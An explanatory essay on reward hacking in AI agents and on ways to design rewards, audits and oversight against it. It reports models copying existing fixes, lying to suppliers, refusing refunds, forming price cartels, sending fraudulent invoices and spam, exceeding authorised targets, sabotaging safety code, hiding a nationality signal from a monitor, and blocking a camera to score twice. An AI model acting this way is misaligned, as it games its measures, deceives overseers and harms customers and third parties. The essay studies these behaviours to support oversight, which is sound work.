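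Nearly every model searched for the existing solution instead of working one out. They usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. At least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose behaviour Gui flagged on only one task, where inspecting the installed software was a reasonable part of the job. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models because they were incompatible with Gui's software.

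Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. The models kept searching even when there was nothing to find, which fits that explanation, but the study did not examine their training. The count may also include some innocent searches, since programmers use many of the same commands in ordinary work. Because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke reward hacking, the results don't show how often it happens in everyday programming.

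A company that wants a bug fixed might be happy for an agent to find an existing fix. But copying makes the score a worse measure of ability, because an agent that is good at finding fixes may fail on a bug that nobody has fixed. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, which makes programming tools, that found one leading model had copied most of its successful fixes. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the sources. Other audits Gui cites found that agents tried shortcuts less often when the prompt named the sources they must not use.

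Reward hacking can also harm people outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as part of an effort to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the developer's own test of one kind of misconduct, but along with Gui's result for Opus 4.8 it suggests that capable models need not behave this way.

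### Running a vending machine for a year

An agent that cannot edit its score may still raise it in ways that harm people, if the score doesn't measure that harm. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine business in San Francisco, with a year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. The prompt states that the model will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

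A model can increase its balance by stocking what people want, keeping the machine full and finding cheaper suppliers, or by deceiving suppliers, refusing refunds and agreeing with rivals to keep prices high. A dollar earned either way adds the same amount to the balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both how much money the models had and how they behaved. The balances come from runs in which each model operated a vending machine alone. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, in which several models have machines at the same location and can email one another.

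| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
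| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the figure up. For example, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

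If the model then sold 1,000 sodas at $2 each, its profit on them would rise from $650 to $1,000, and the extra $350 would come from the supplier. Honest bargaining might have won part of that discount, so $350 is the most the lie could have earned. Nobody could tell from the bank balance how much of the $350 came from the lie. Andon Labs found the lie by comparing what the model wrote in its emails with what the model knew.

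The most profitable model never lied, so a high score did not require dishonesty. This doesn't show that lying was unprofitable, because the models also differ in how well they run a business. A dishonest model might have earned even less if it had told the truth.

Comparing successive Claude models has the same problem, but it does show that a customer who looked only at the money would go back to an older model that behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also earned less. On Andon Labs' September leaderboard, the older Opus 4.7 was third with $10,937, while Opus 4.8 was not in the top ten.

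Opus 5.5 likewise gave up the cartels that Opus 5 had formed. It earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 in solo runs, but the end of the cartels cannot explain this because solo runs have no rivals to collude with. The difference may be chance, since Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5's balance alone.

### Cartels among competing models

Competition gives the models new ways to make money at others' expense. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

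Later models differed in whether they colluded. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one case it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5.5, released later, did not collude.

The cartels sometimes broke down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to Opus 5 and Kimi K3 and soon sold below it. Breaking the agreement hurt the rivals who had trusted it but helped customers, who paid less. A judge who scored the models on how well they kept their promises to one another would have counted this as misconduct.

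These tests arguably invite ruthless behaviour. The prompt makes money the only criterion, and human buyers also bluff when they negotiate. The victims are also simulated, and a model that realises this may see its lies as moves in a game. It is therefore risky to assume that the models would deceive real suppliers as often. Scoring only profit is still a problem, though, because a real company could also tell an agent to maximise profit and check only the accounts.

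A model's score can also change when it recognises the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from its paper. The model suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and thought customer complaints might be part of the test. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. Its balance may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real vending machine.

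### Businesses with real money

Two experiments avoided this problem by giving models real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300 and a computer, with instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Together, the seven models sent $12,431 in false invoices and 2,797 spam emails, and earned no revenue. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices.

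Another model, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row and earned nothing, the same as Qwen. A sanction based on revenue would treat Qwen's attempted fraud as an unsuccessful business idea. If the recipients had paid even one dollar in twenty, Qwen would have earned about $600 and come first.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranks models by the profit of real businesses that they invent themselves. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports, three current models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money:

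| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything, largely because it spent little. A model that did nothing would have beaten it. A new business pays for advertising immediately but may wait weeks for customers, so profit after three days mostly measures how little a model has spent. A company that dropped the models with the largest early losses could end up favoring models that do little.

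Together, the two experiments suggest that current models are still poor at starting a business from nothing in a few days. They are weaker evidence about how much harm a model would do in an established company, where it would have customers to serve and perhaps less reason to send spam, but also more people to exploit if it were dishonest.

### How reward hacking can spread to other behaviour

Reward hacking learned on some tests can spread to others. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the checking program, trained models to exploit some of the flaws, and tested them on the others. After this training, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models exploited the unfamiliar flaws more often whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

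*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, reported a more worrying effect. Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic training tasks where it could cheat. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

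Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misalignment. When the training instructions instead described reward hacking as acceptable, misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time.

A likely explanation is that the model's original training text links cheating with bad character, except when the cheating is permitted. Rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions may therefore strengthen a general tendency to misbehave.

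In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model. They gave it 103 programming problems with hints about how to cheat and deliberately incorrect tests that a correct program would fail. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training.

The researchers then scored the models from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another AI model probed for bad behaviour. In the other two, the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague at a trading firm to expand its own role. Across five training runs, models that cheated without permission averaged 0.25 to 0.36, clearly worse than models that never learned to cheat. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as those that never learned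 to.

Two models could therefore cheat on the same tests and get the same reward but behave very differently elsewhere. A developer who saw only their scores could not tell them apart.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards it expressed approval of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, so its stated opinion of reward hacking would have been falsely reassuring. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than the five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 126.

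Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less clear. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open-weight models of several sizes on programming contests. The models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned only inconsistently. Giving them permission to cheat had no measurable benefit. In a discussion of the results, the researchers agreed that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made the test of permission hard to interpret.

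*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone without becoming severely misaligned. Anthropic's model did become misaligned, which could be partly because Anthropic had also trained it on documents about the tricks. But such documents are not necessary for misalignment, since Jose and Stastny produced it with only hints in the prompt.

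Reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment but does not always, and nobody yet knows which models and training tasks are most at risk. The experiments also define misalignment differently, so their rates are not comparable. Changing the instructions takes little effort and has worked well in two of the studies. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might then pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when something in its situation triggers the old behaviour.

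Fixing the check removes the need to give the model permission to cheat. When Jose and Stastny still rewarded results but trained the same model on a version of their tasks without the loopholes, its misalignment did not increase. The problem came from rewarding results that the model could obtain by cheating.

### Large gains where the check is sound

Outcome rewards have also helped make models far more capable. They suit mathematics well, because an automatic check can reject a wrong answer however persuasive the explanation is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems, which it could not have done by copying existing solutions.

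OpenAI credits the model's abilities to initial training on text, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, so we can't tell how much came from outcome rewards. The forecasting experiments isolate the effect of those rewards better, because the same model became more accurate after training on how events turned out. In both fields, the model has little influence over the correct answer.

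Gains in a business are harder to interpret. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.3 started with $500 and ended with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7 ended with an average of $10,537. Much of the increase must come from real skill, since a model that could not keep a machine stocked would have little to sell, however much it lied. But Grok 4.7 also refused most refunds and hid duplicate shipments, and the final balance does not show how much of the increase came from treating customers and suppliers unfairly.

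### From test tasks to real work

The programming experiments probably overstate the risk that AI systems judged on real-world results will tamper with the measurement. An agent that can rewrite a test program usually cannot change a customer's bank balance or the weather. Where an agent can access its own score, keeping an independent copy of the measurement out of its reach is a fairly easy solution.

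This protection would not have helped in the vending machine simulation. The models did not tamper with their balances, and the simulation's rules counted the money as theirs. But the score left out the effects on everyone else, much as a fee for closed cases leaves out the customers who gave up. A company could partly correct this by subtracting the cost of refused refunds and unpaid goods from the agent's profit, which would make honest service relatively more rewarding.

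Such a correction depends on somebody noticing the harm. A customer knows when a machine has taken her money and the operator refuses to refund it. But the supplier that matched the $1.00 price for sodas had no reason to complain, because it did not know the competing offer was invented.

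## Combining outcome penalties with inspection of the work

Andon Labs caught the invented soda price only by reading the agent's emails. Scoring outcomes reduces how much people have to read, but someone still has to decide which outcome to count, how bad a result must be to deserve a penalty, and whether the score leaves out any harm.

Choosing the cut-off takes judgment as well as data, because the company has to weigh the harm of keeping a bad system against the harm of dropping a good one. In the 25-complaint test, with one bad system in ten, raising the cut-off from 80% to 85% catches 2 or 3 more bad systems in every 100 but drops about 14 more good ones. The stricter cut-off is better only if keeping a bad system does at least six times as much harm as dropping a good one.

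### Rewarding steps or final answers in training

Researchers first compared feedback on answers with feedback on working by using school mathematics, where people can check both. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained some language models only on whether the final answer was right and others on solutions written by people. The two groups got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%.

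The models' reasoning differed more. When the final answer was correct, the best model that learned directly from final answers had made a mistake in its working 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with feedback on its steps. These figures are uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both checkers saw it, and rise to 22.8% if one checker was enough.

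Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right or wrong. Its scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. A language model trained on those scores made mistakes in its working only 5.5% of the time. Outcome feedback can therefore teach a reward model something about good working, perhaps because bad working seldom leads to the right answer in arithmetic.

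*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems. The researchers paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. For a correct solution, these labels give a reward model no more information than the answer does, but for a wrong solution they also show where the first mistake is. When reward models chose among 100 attempts at each of 234 recent exam questions, the one trained on steps chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on answers.

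But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the solver to raise its score, so the experiment does not show how reliable step scores remain under such training. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) suggests that they can fail. When the researchers trained models directly on combined step scores, the scores rose while the number of correct answers stayed flat.

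VeriGate, the method Agrawal and colleagues propose, compares a model's attempts by their answers and uses step scores only when the answers give no guidance. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all of eight attempts about two times in three, and it then learns nothing from group relative training based on outcomes alone. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate raised average accuracy by about 20% for one small model and 12% for a larger one. One weakness is that the step scores matched correctness least well on the hardest problems, where the method has to rely on them.

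Step rewards can also improve answers while making the reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on school mathematics and rewarded each step that matched a calculation in a reference solution:

| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
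| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Palandye and colleagues measured less valid reasoning in the steps-only model than in the answer-only model, although their abstract says the reverse. The steps-only model tended to write long solutions with repeated or contradictory steps, plausibly because it was rewarded for each matching step. They checked validity on only 45 problems, so the gap between 22% and 40% could be due to chance. The mixture of 90% steps and 10% answer looks best overall, but a mixture of 10% steps and 90% answer produced fewer correct answers than either reward alone.

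An agent's steps are harder to check than the steps of a mathematical solution. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Process evaluation then also depends on outcomes, with their noise and delay. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to find the first mistake in a piece of work even though their reward depended only on their final verdict. They improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on agents' work, generally less than on mathematics. If an agent fails because it never looked something up, there is no wrong step to find.

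### When step rewards lead to the best result

Even accurate step rewards can teach an agent to do the wrong thing. Suppose a maintenance agent can restart a failed server immediately or read the error log first. Reading the log leads to a lasting repair more often. A checker gives 6 points for the restart and 1 point for whatever follows it. It gives 2 points for reading the log and 7 points for the repair that follows.

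The agent's choice depends on how much credit an action receives for points earned in later steps. If training multiplies later points by γ, the restart is worth 6 + γ and reading the log is worth 2 + 7γ. The agent will learn to read the log only if γ is greater than two thirds. With a smaller γ, it will learn to restart the server, even though the checker gave more total points to the route that starts with reading the log.

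Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the general condition: learning to maximise step rewards is certain to produce the best final result if and only if, in every situation, each action that is best for total step reward is also best for the final result. The step rewards do not have to be accurate in any other way, so doubling them all, for example, would not change the agent's choices.

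A developer who can observe the final result can meet this condition by rewarding changes in estimated progress. If the estimate rises from 30% to 50%, the agent earns 0.2 points, and if it falls back to 30%, the agent loses them. As long as every finished job ends at the same level of estimated progress, these points add up to the same total on every route, so they guide the agent without changing which route is best.

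To test the condition, Wu and colleagues trained models to consult diagnostic tools before answering a question, in a task simple enough that the researchers could calculate the best strategy. Models rewarded for the final result came close to that strategy. Models rewarded for immediate progress chose whichever tool was likely to bring the biggest improvement at the next step. As the researchers raised γ, the models switched to the better strategy between 0.5 and 0.7. The tasks were small and the step scores were written by hand, so the results are little guide to how much error in a learned checker an agent could tolerate.

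### A better judge may still lack the information

Replacing a weak inspector with a stronger one helps only if the work contains the evidence the inspector needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an AI agent edit a website to get more people to sign up. A simulator worked out how many of a fixed group of users would do so, based on features such as the size of the page and the number of steps. The agent proposed six changes in each run, and Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which to keep, with three runs of each:

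| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that did not help | Sign-ups at the end (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 77 |
| A stronger AI judge | 44% | 87 |
| The simulated number of sign-ups | None, by definition | 113 |

The agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements. The judge could read the pages, the edits and its own earlier verdicts, and it had instructions to reject changes without good evidence. It still kept 4 of the 10 changes that did not help and rejected 3 of the 8 that did. In one case it approved a new section with a list of benefits, which made the page heavier and led to 23 fewer sign-ups.

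The judge's reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design, but nothing in the files showed how these users would respond. When Park and Choi changed the task to meeting a written specification, the judge could check the work from the files and made no mistakes. The study was a pilot with simulated users and few runs, so the exact percentages mean little. The contrast between the two tasks is more convincing because the judge was the same in both.

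The rule based on sign-ups also mistakenly approved a change that removed the step verifying users' email addresses, because sign-ups rose. The judge rejected the same kind of change because it would let in unverified users. Although the judge could not predict what would raise the count, it could recognise an increase that might be worthless to the business. A company could use the count to choose among changes and have the judge look only for harm that the count omits.

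### Training an agent to look only one step ahead

An agent trained with both step rewards and outcome rewards can still use an early step to make a later one easier to fake. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that removes the incentive to do this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its own reward and all the rewards that follow:

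*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate, *a*₁, of how useful the action will be:

*r*₁ + *a*₁

In the server example, an overseer who knows that error logs help with repairs would give the agent a high score for reading one, before anyone knew whether the repair had worked. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. If it finds a trick that brings a reward three steps later, that reward does not reinforce the first step.

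Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI rater checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any code would pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code.

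In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used only the summaries to decide whether to approve them. The researchers invented the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. Under MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

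The researchers suspect that the ordinary model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with a box so it could score twice. With MONA, the agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

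MONA depends on people approving a step because it seems sensible, without waiting to see how it turns out. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signal came back because a summary that revealed nationality now earned more approval. A developer who used later outcomes to correct the approval scores could cause the same problem. Keeping only the trained models with the best results would also restore some of the pressure, though choosing among a few finished models is a much weaker search than training.

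The main drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned that move under MONA. An agent can still do better than its overseer, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert.

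MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. An agent can also try to make a bad step look good to whoever approves it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which gives the overseer more steps to approve. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025. Their experiments do not show how well human overseers would perform, because AI raters gave the approval in two of them and a formula gave it in the third.

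### Audits triggered by results

Approving every step brings back the workload that outcome scoring was supposed to reduce. A company can avoid most of that work by inspecting only the systems with suspicious results. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, compares this use of measurement to listening to a car engine. A driver can seldom tell from a strange noise which part has failed, but the noise is a good reason to open the bonnet.

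Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI systems are bad, and a test based on their results misjudges 10% of both good and bad systems. It flags 45 bad systems and 95 good ones. An auditor then inspects all 140 and misjudges 5% of them, independently of the test. The audit confirms about 43 of the bad systems and wrongly condemns about 5 good ones:

| Method | Inspections | Bad systems penalised | Good systems penalised |
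|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0 | 45 | 95 |
| Audit of every system | 1,000 | 48 | 48 |
| Audit of flagged systems | 140 | 43 | 5 |

Auditing every system catches about five more bad systems but takes seven times as many inspections and penalises about ten times as many good systems. The combined method works better because it penalises a good system only if the system has a bad outcome by chance and the inspection then wrongly faults it. This happens to only 0.5% of good systems, which is low enough to remove the upper limit on the penalty in Lo and Zhao's example. Doing 140 inspections instead of 1,000 also lets the company spend seven times as long on each, which might make a 5% error rate possible.

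These figures depend on the two errors being independent. Suppose a faulty data feed makes a good system produce bad results, and the auditor then reads logs that came through the same feed. The audit will probably repeat the test's mistake. If we keep both error rates and vary only the correlation between the errors, the results change as follows:

| Correlation between errors | Bad systems penalised | Good systems penalised | Share of penalised systems that are good |
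|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 43 | 17 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 44 | 36 | 45% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 45 | 48 | 51% |

Correlation between the auditor's errors and the test's hardly changes how many bad systems the company catches, but it removes most of the protection for good ones. At the maximum correlation, the auditor errs only on systems that the test has already misjudged. To keep the errors separate, the company can give auditors evidence that the test did not use, and avoid telling them which systems failed. It then has to include some systems that passed, or the auditors will assume that every system they see failed.

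An auditor can also find out why the results were bad. The soybeans penalised their bacteria for a shortage that argon had caused, but an auditor could have noticed the argon. Like a negligence trial, this kind of audit examines the work only after something has gone wrong. Auditors will need more than a model's visible reasoning, which the UK AI Security Institute has reported is becoming a weaker guide to what frontier models do.

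If nobody can inspect the work, a second round of results can replace the audit. With another independent 10% error rate, it would penalise about 41 bad systems and 10 good ones. This requires no expertise, but the bad systems stay in use while more results come in. It also would not clear a good system whose results are poor for a lasting reason, such as unusually difficult customers.

Auditing only poor results would miss an agent that makes money by lying to suppliers, because its results look excellent. The company should therefore inspect unusually good results too. In the earlier example, 97% of the support agents that closed at least 40 more cases than normal were using a trick, so inspecting a few of them would have exposed it.

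Random inspections can find problems that don't show up in the results, but a single failed inspection is a poor basis for a penalty. After the test, only 5 of the 860 unflagged systems are bad. If the auditor inspects a tenth of them at random, the auditor will wrongly fail about 4 good systems and catch a bad one only about half the time. A system that fails a random inspection should get a second, independent one before it is penalized.

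### Measures that are harder to game

A vendor that knows what triggers an audit can try to stay just inside the limit. Manheim describes several ways to make this harder, including keeping measures secret, choosing them at random, using several at once, and deciding which to use after the work is done.

Secrecy works best when people understand the goal but not how the evaluator will measure it. For example, students who know the subject of an exam but not the questions have to study the subject. People gradually work out a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded, so Manheim recommends changing it after one use. Secrecy is less useful in training, which strengthens any behavior that raises the reward, so a model can learn to exploit a measure that nobody has described to it. Developers can still keep a measure out of training and use it only as a check, as Farquhar and colleagues did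 with their better programming tests.

Choosing which measure to use at random makes gaming any one measure less profitable. Suppose a company has four measures of a support agent's work, and the vendor can fake one of them. If the company bases each month's bonus on a randomly drawn measure, the fake raises the bonus in one month out of four on average. Averaging all four measures would reduce the vendor's expected gain by just as much. For a model trained to raise its average reward, the random draw only adds noise. The practical advantage of a random draw is that the company has to collect only one measure each month, so it may be able to use expensive ones, such as phoning customers.

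Using several measures fails if one trick improves them all. Manheim's example is a school that tests more subjects to get a fuller picture of learning, which doesn't help if the students cheat on every test. A support agent's figures for closed cases, conversation length and repeat contacts can all improve because customers give up. It helps to add a measure that the same trick would make worse, such as the share of customers who cancel.

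Choosing the measure afterwards lets the evaluator ignore any measure that the vendor has obviously gamed, but it also lets a dishonest buyer pick whichever one makes the vendor look worst. Manheim suggests announcing a set of measures in advance and allowing the evaluator only to drop some or change their weights, preferably with an outsider deciding. The vendor still doesn't find out what counted until afterwards, so it learns less from the result.

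All four methods make the system seem less fair or harder to understand, and an honest vendor may charge more to accept the uncertainty. They also do nothing against an agent that can alter the records, so the company still has to keep the measurements out of the agent's reach.

### Holding people accountable for process or results

At present, penalties deter AI misconduct mainly through the people who build and run the systems, so it matters how people respond to being held accountable for outcomes or for process. Laboratory experiments in the 1990s mostly favoured process accountability. People who expected to explain how they had reached a judgement tended to consider more of the evidence than people who expected to answer only for the result. In 1992 the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people accountable for their process put less additional money into a failing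 product than people accountable for the outcome, who may have hoped that spending more would rescue the result.

In a much longer experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament reported in 2017, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. The outcome group, accountable for accuracy, forecast better than the process group, accountable for following good methods, and the gap grew over time. But the process group shared more useful knowledge, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. A third group, accountable for both, forecast better than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

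Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A laboratory subject who makes a single judgement cannot learn from the result, whereas forecasters who see hundreds of questions settled can find out which of their habits work. By that reasoning, a company that runs a customer service agent should answer mainly for the agent's results, which arrive every day. A company whose agent could cause a rare disaster should also have to show how it tests and supervises the agent, because it may never get a result to learn from.
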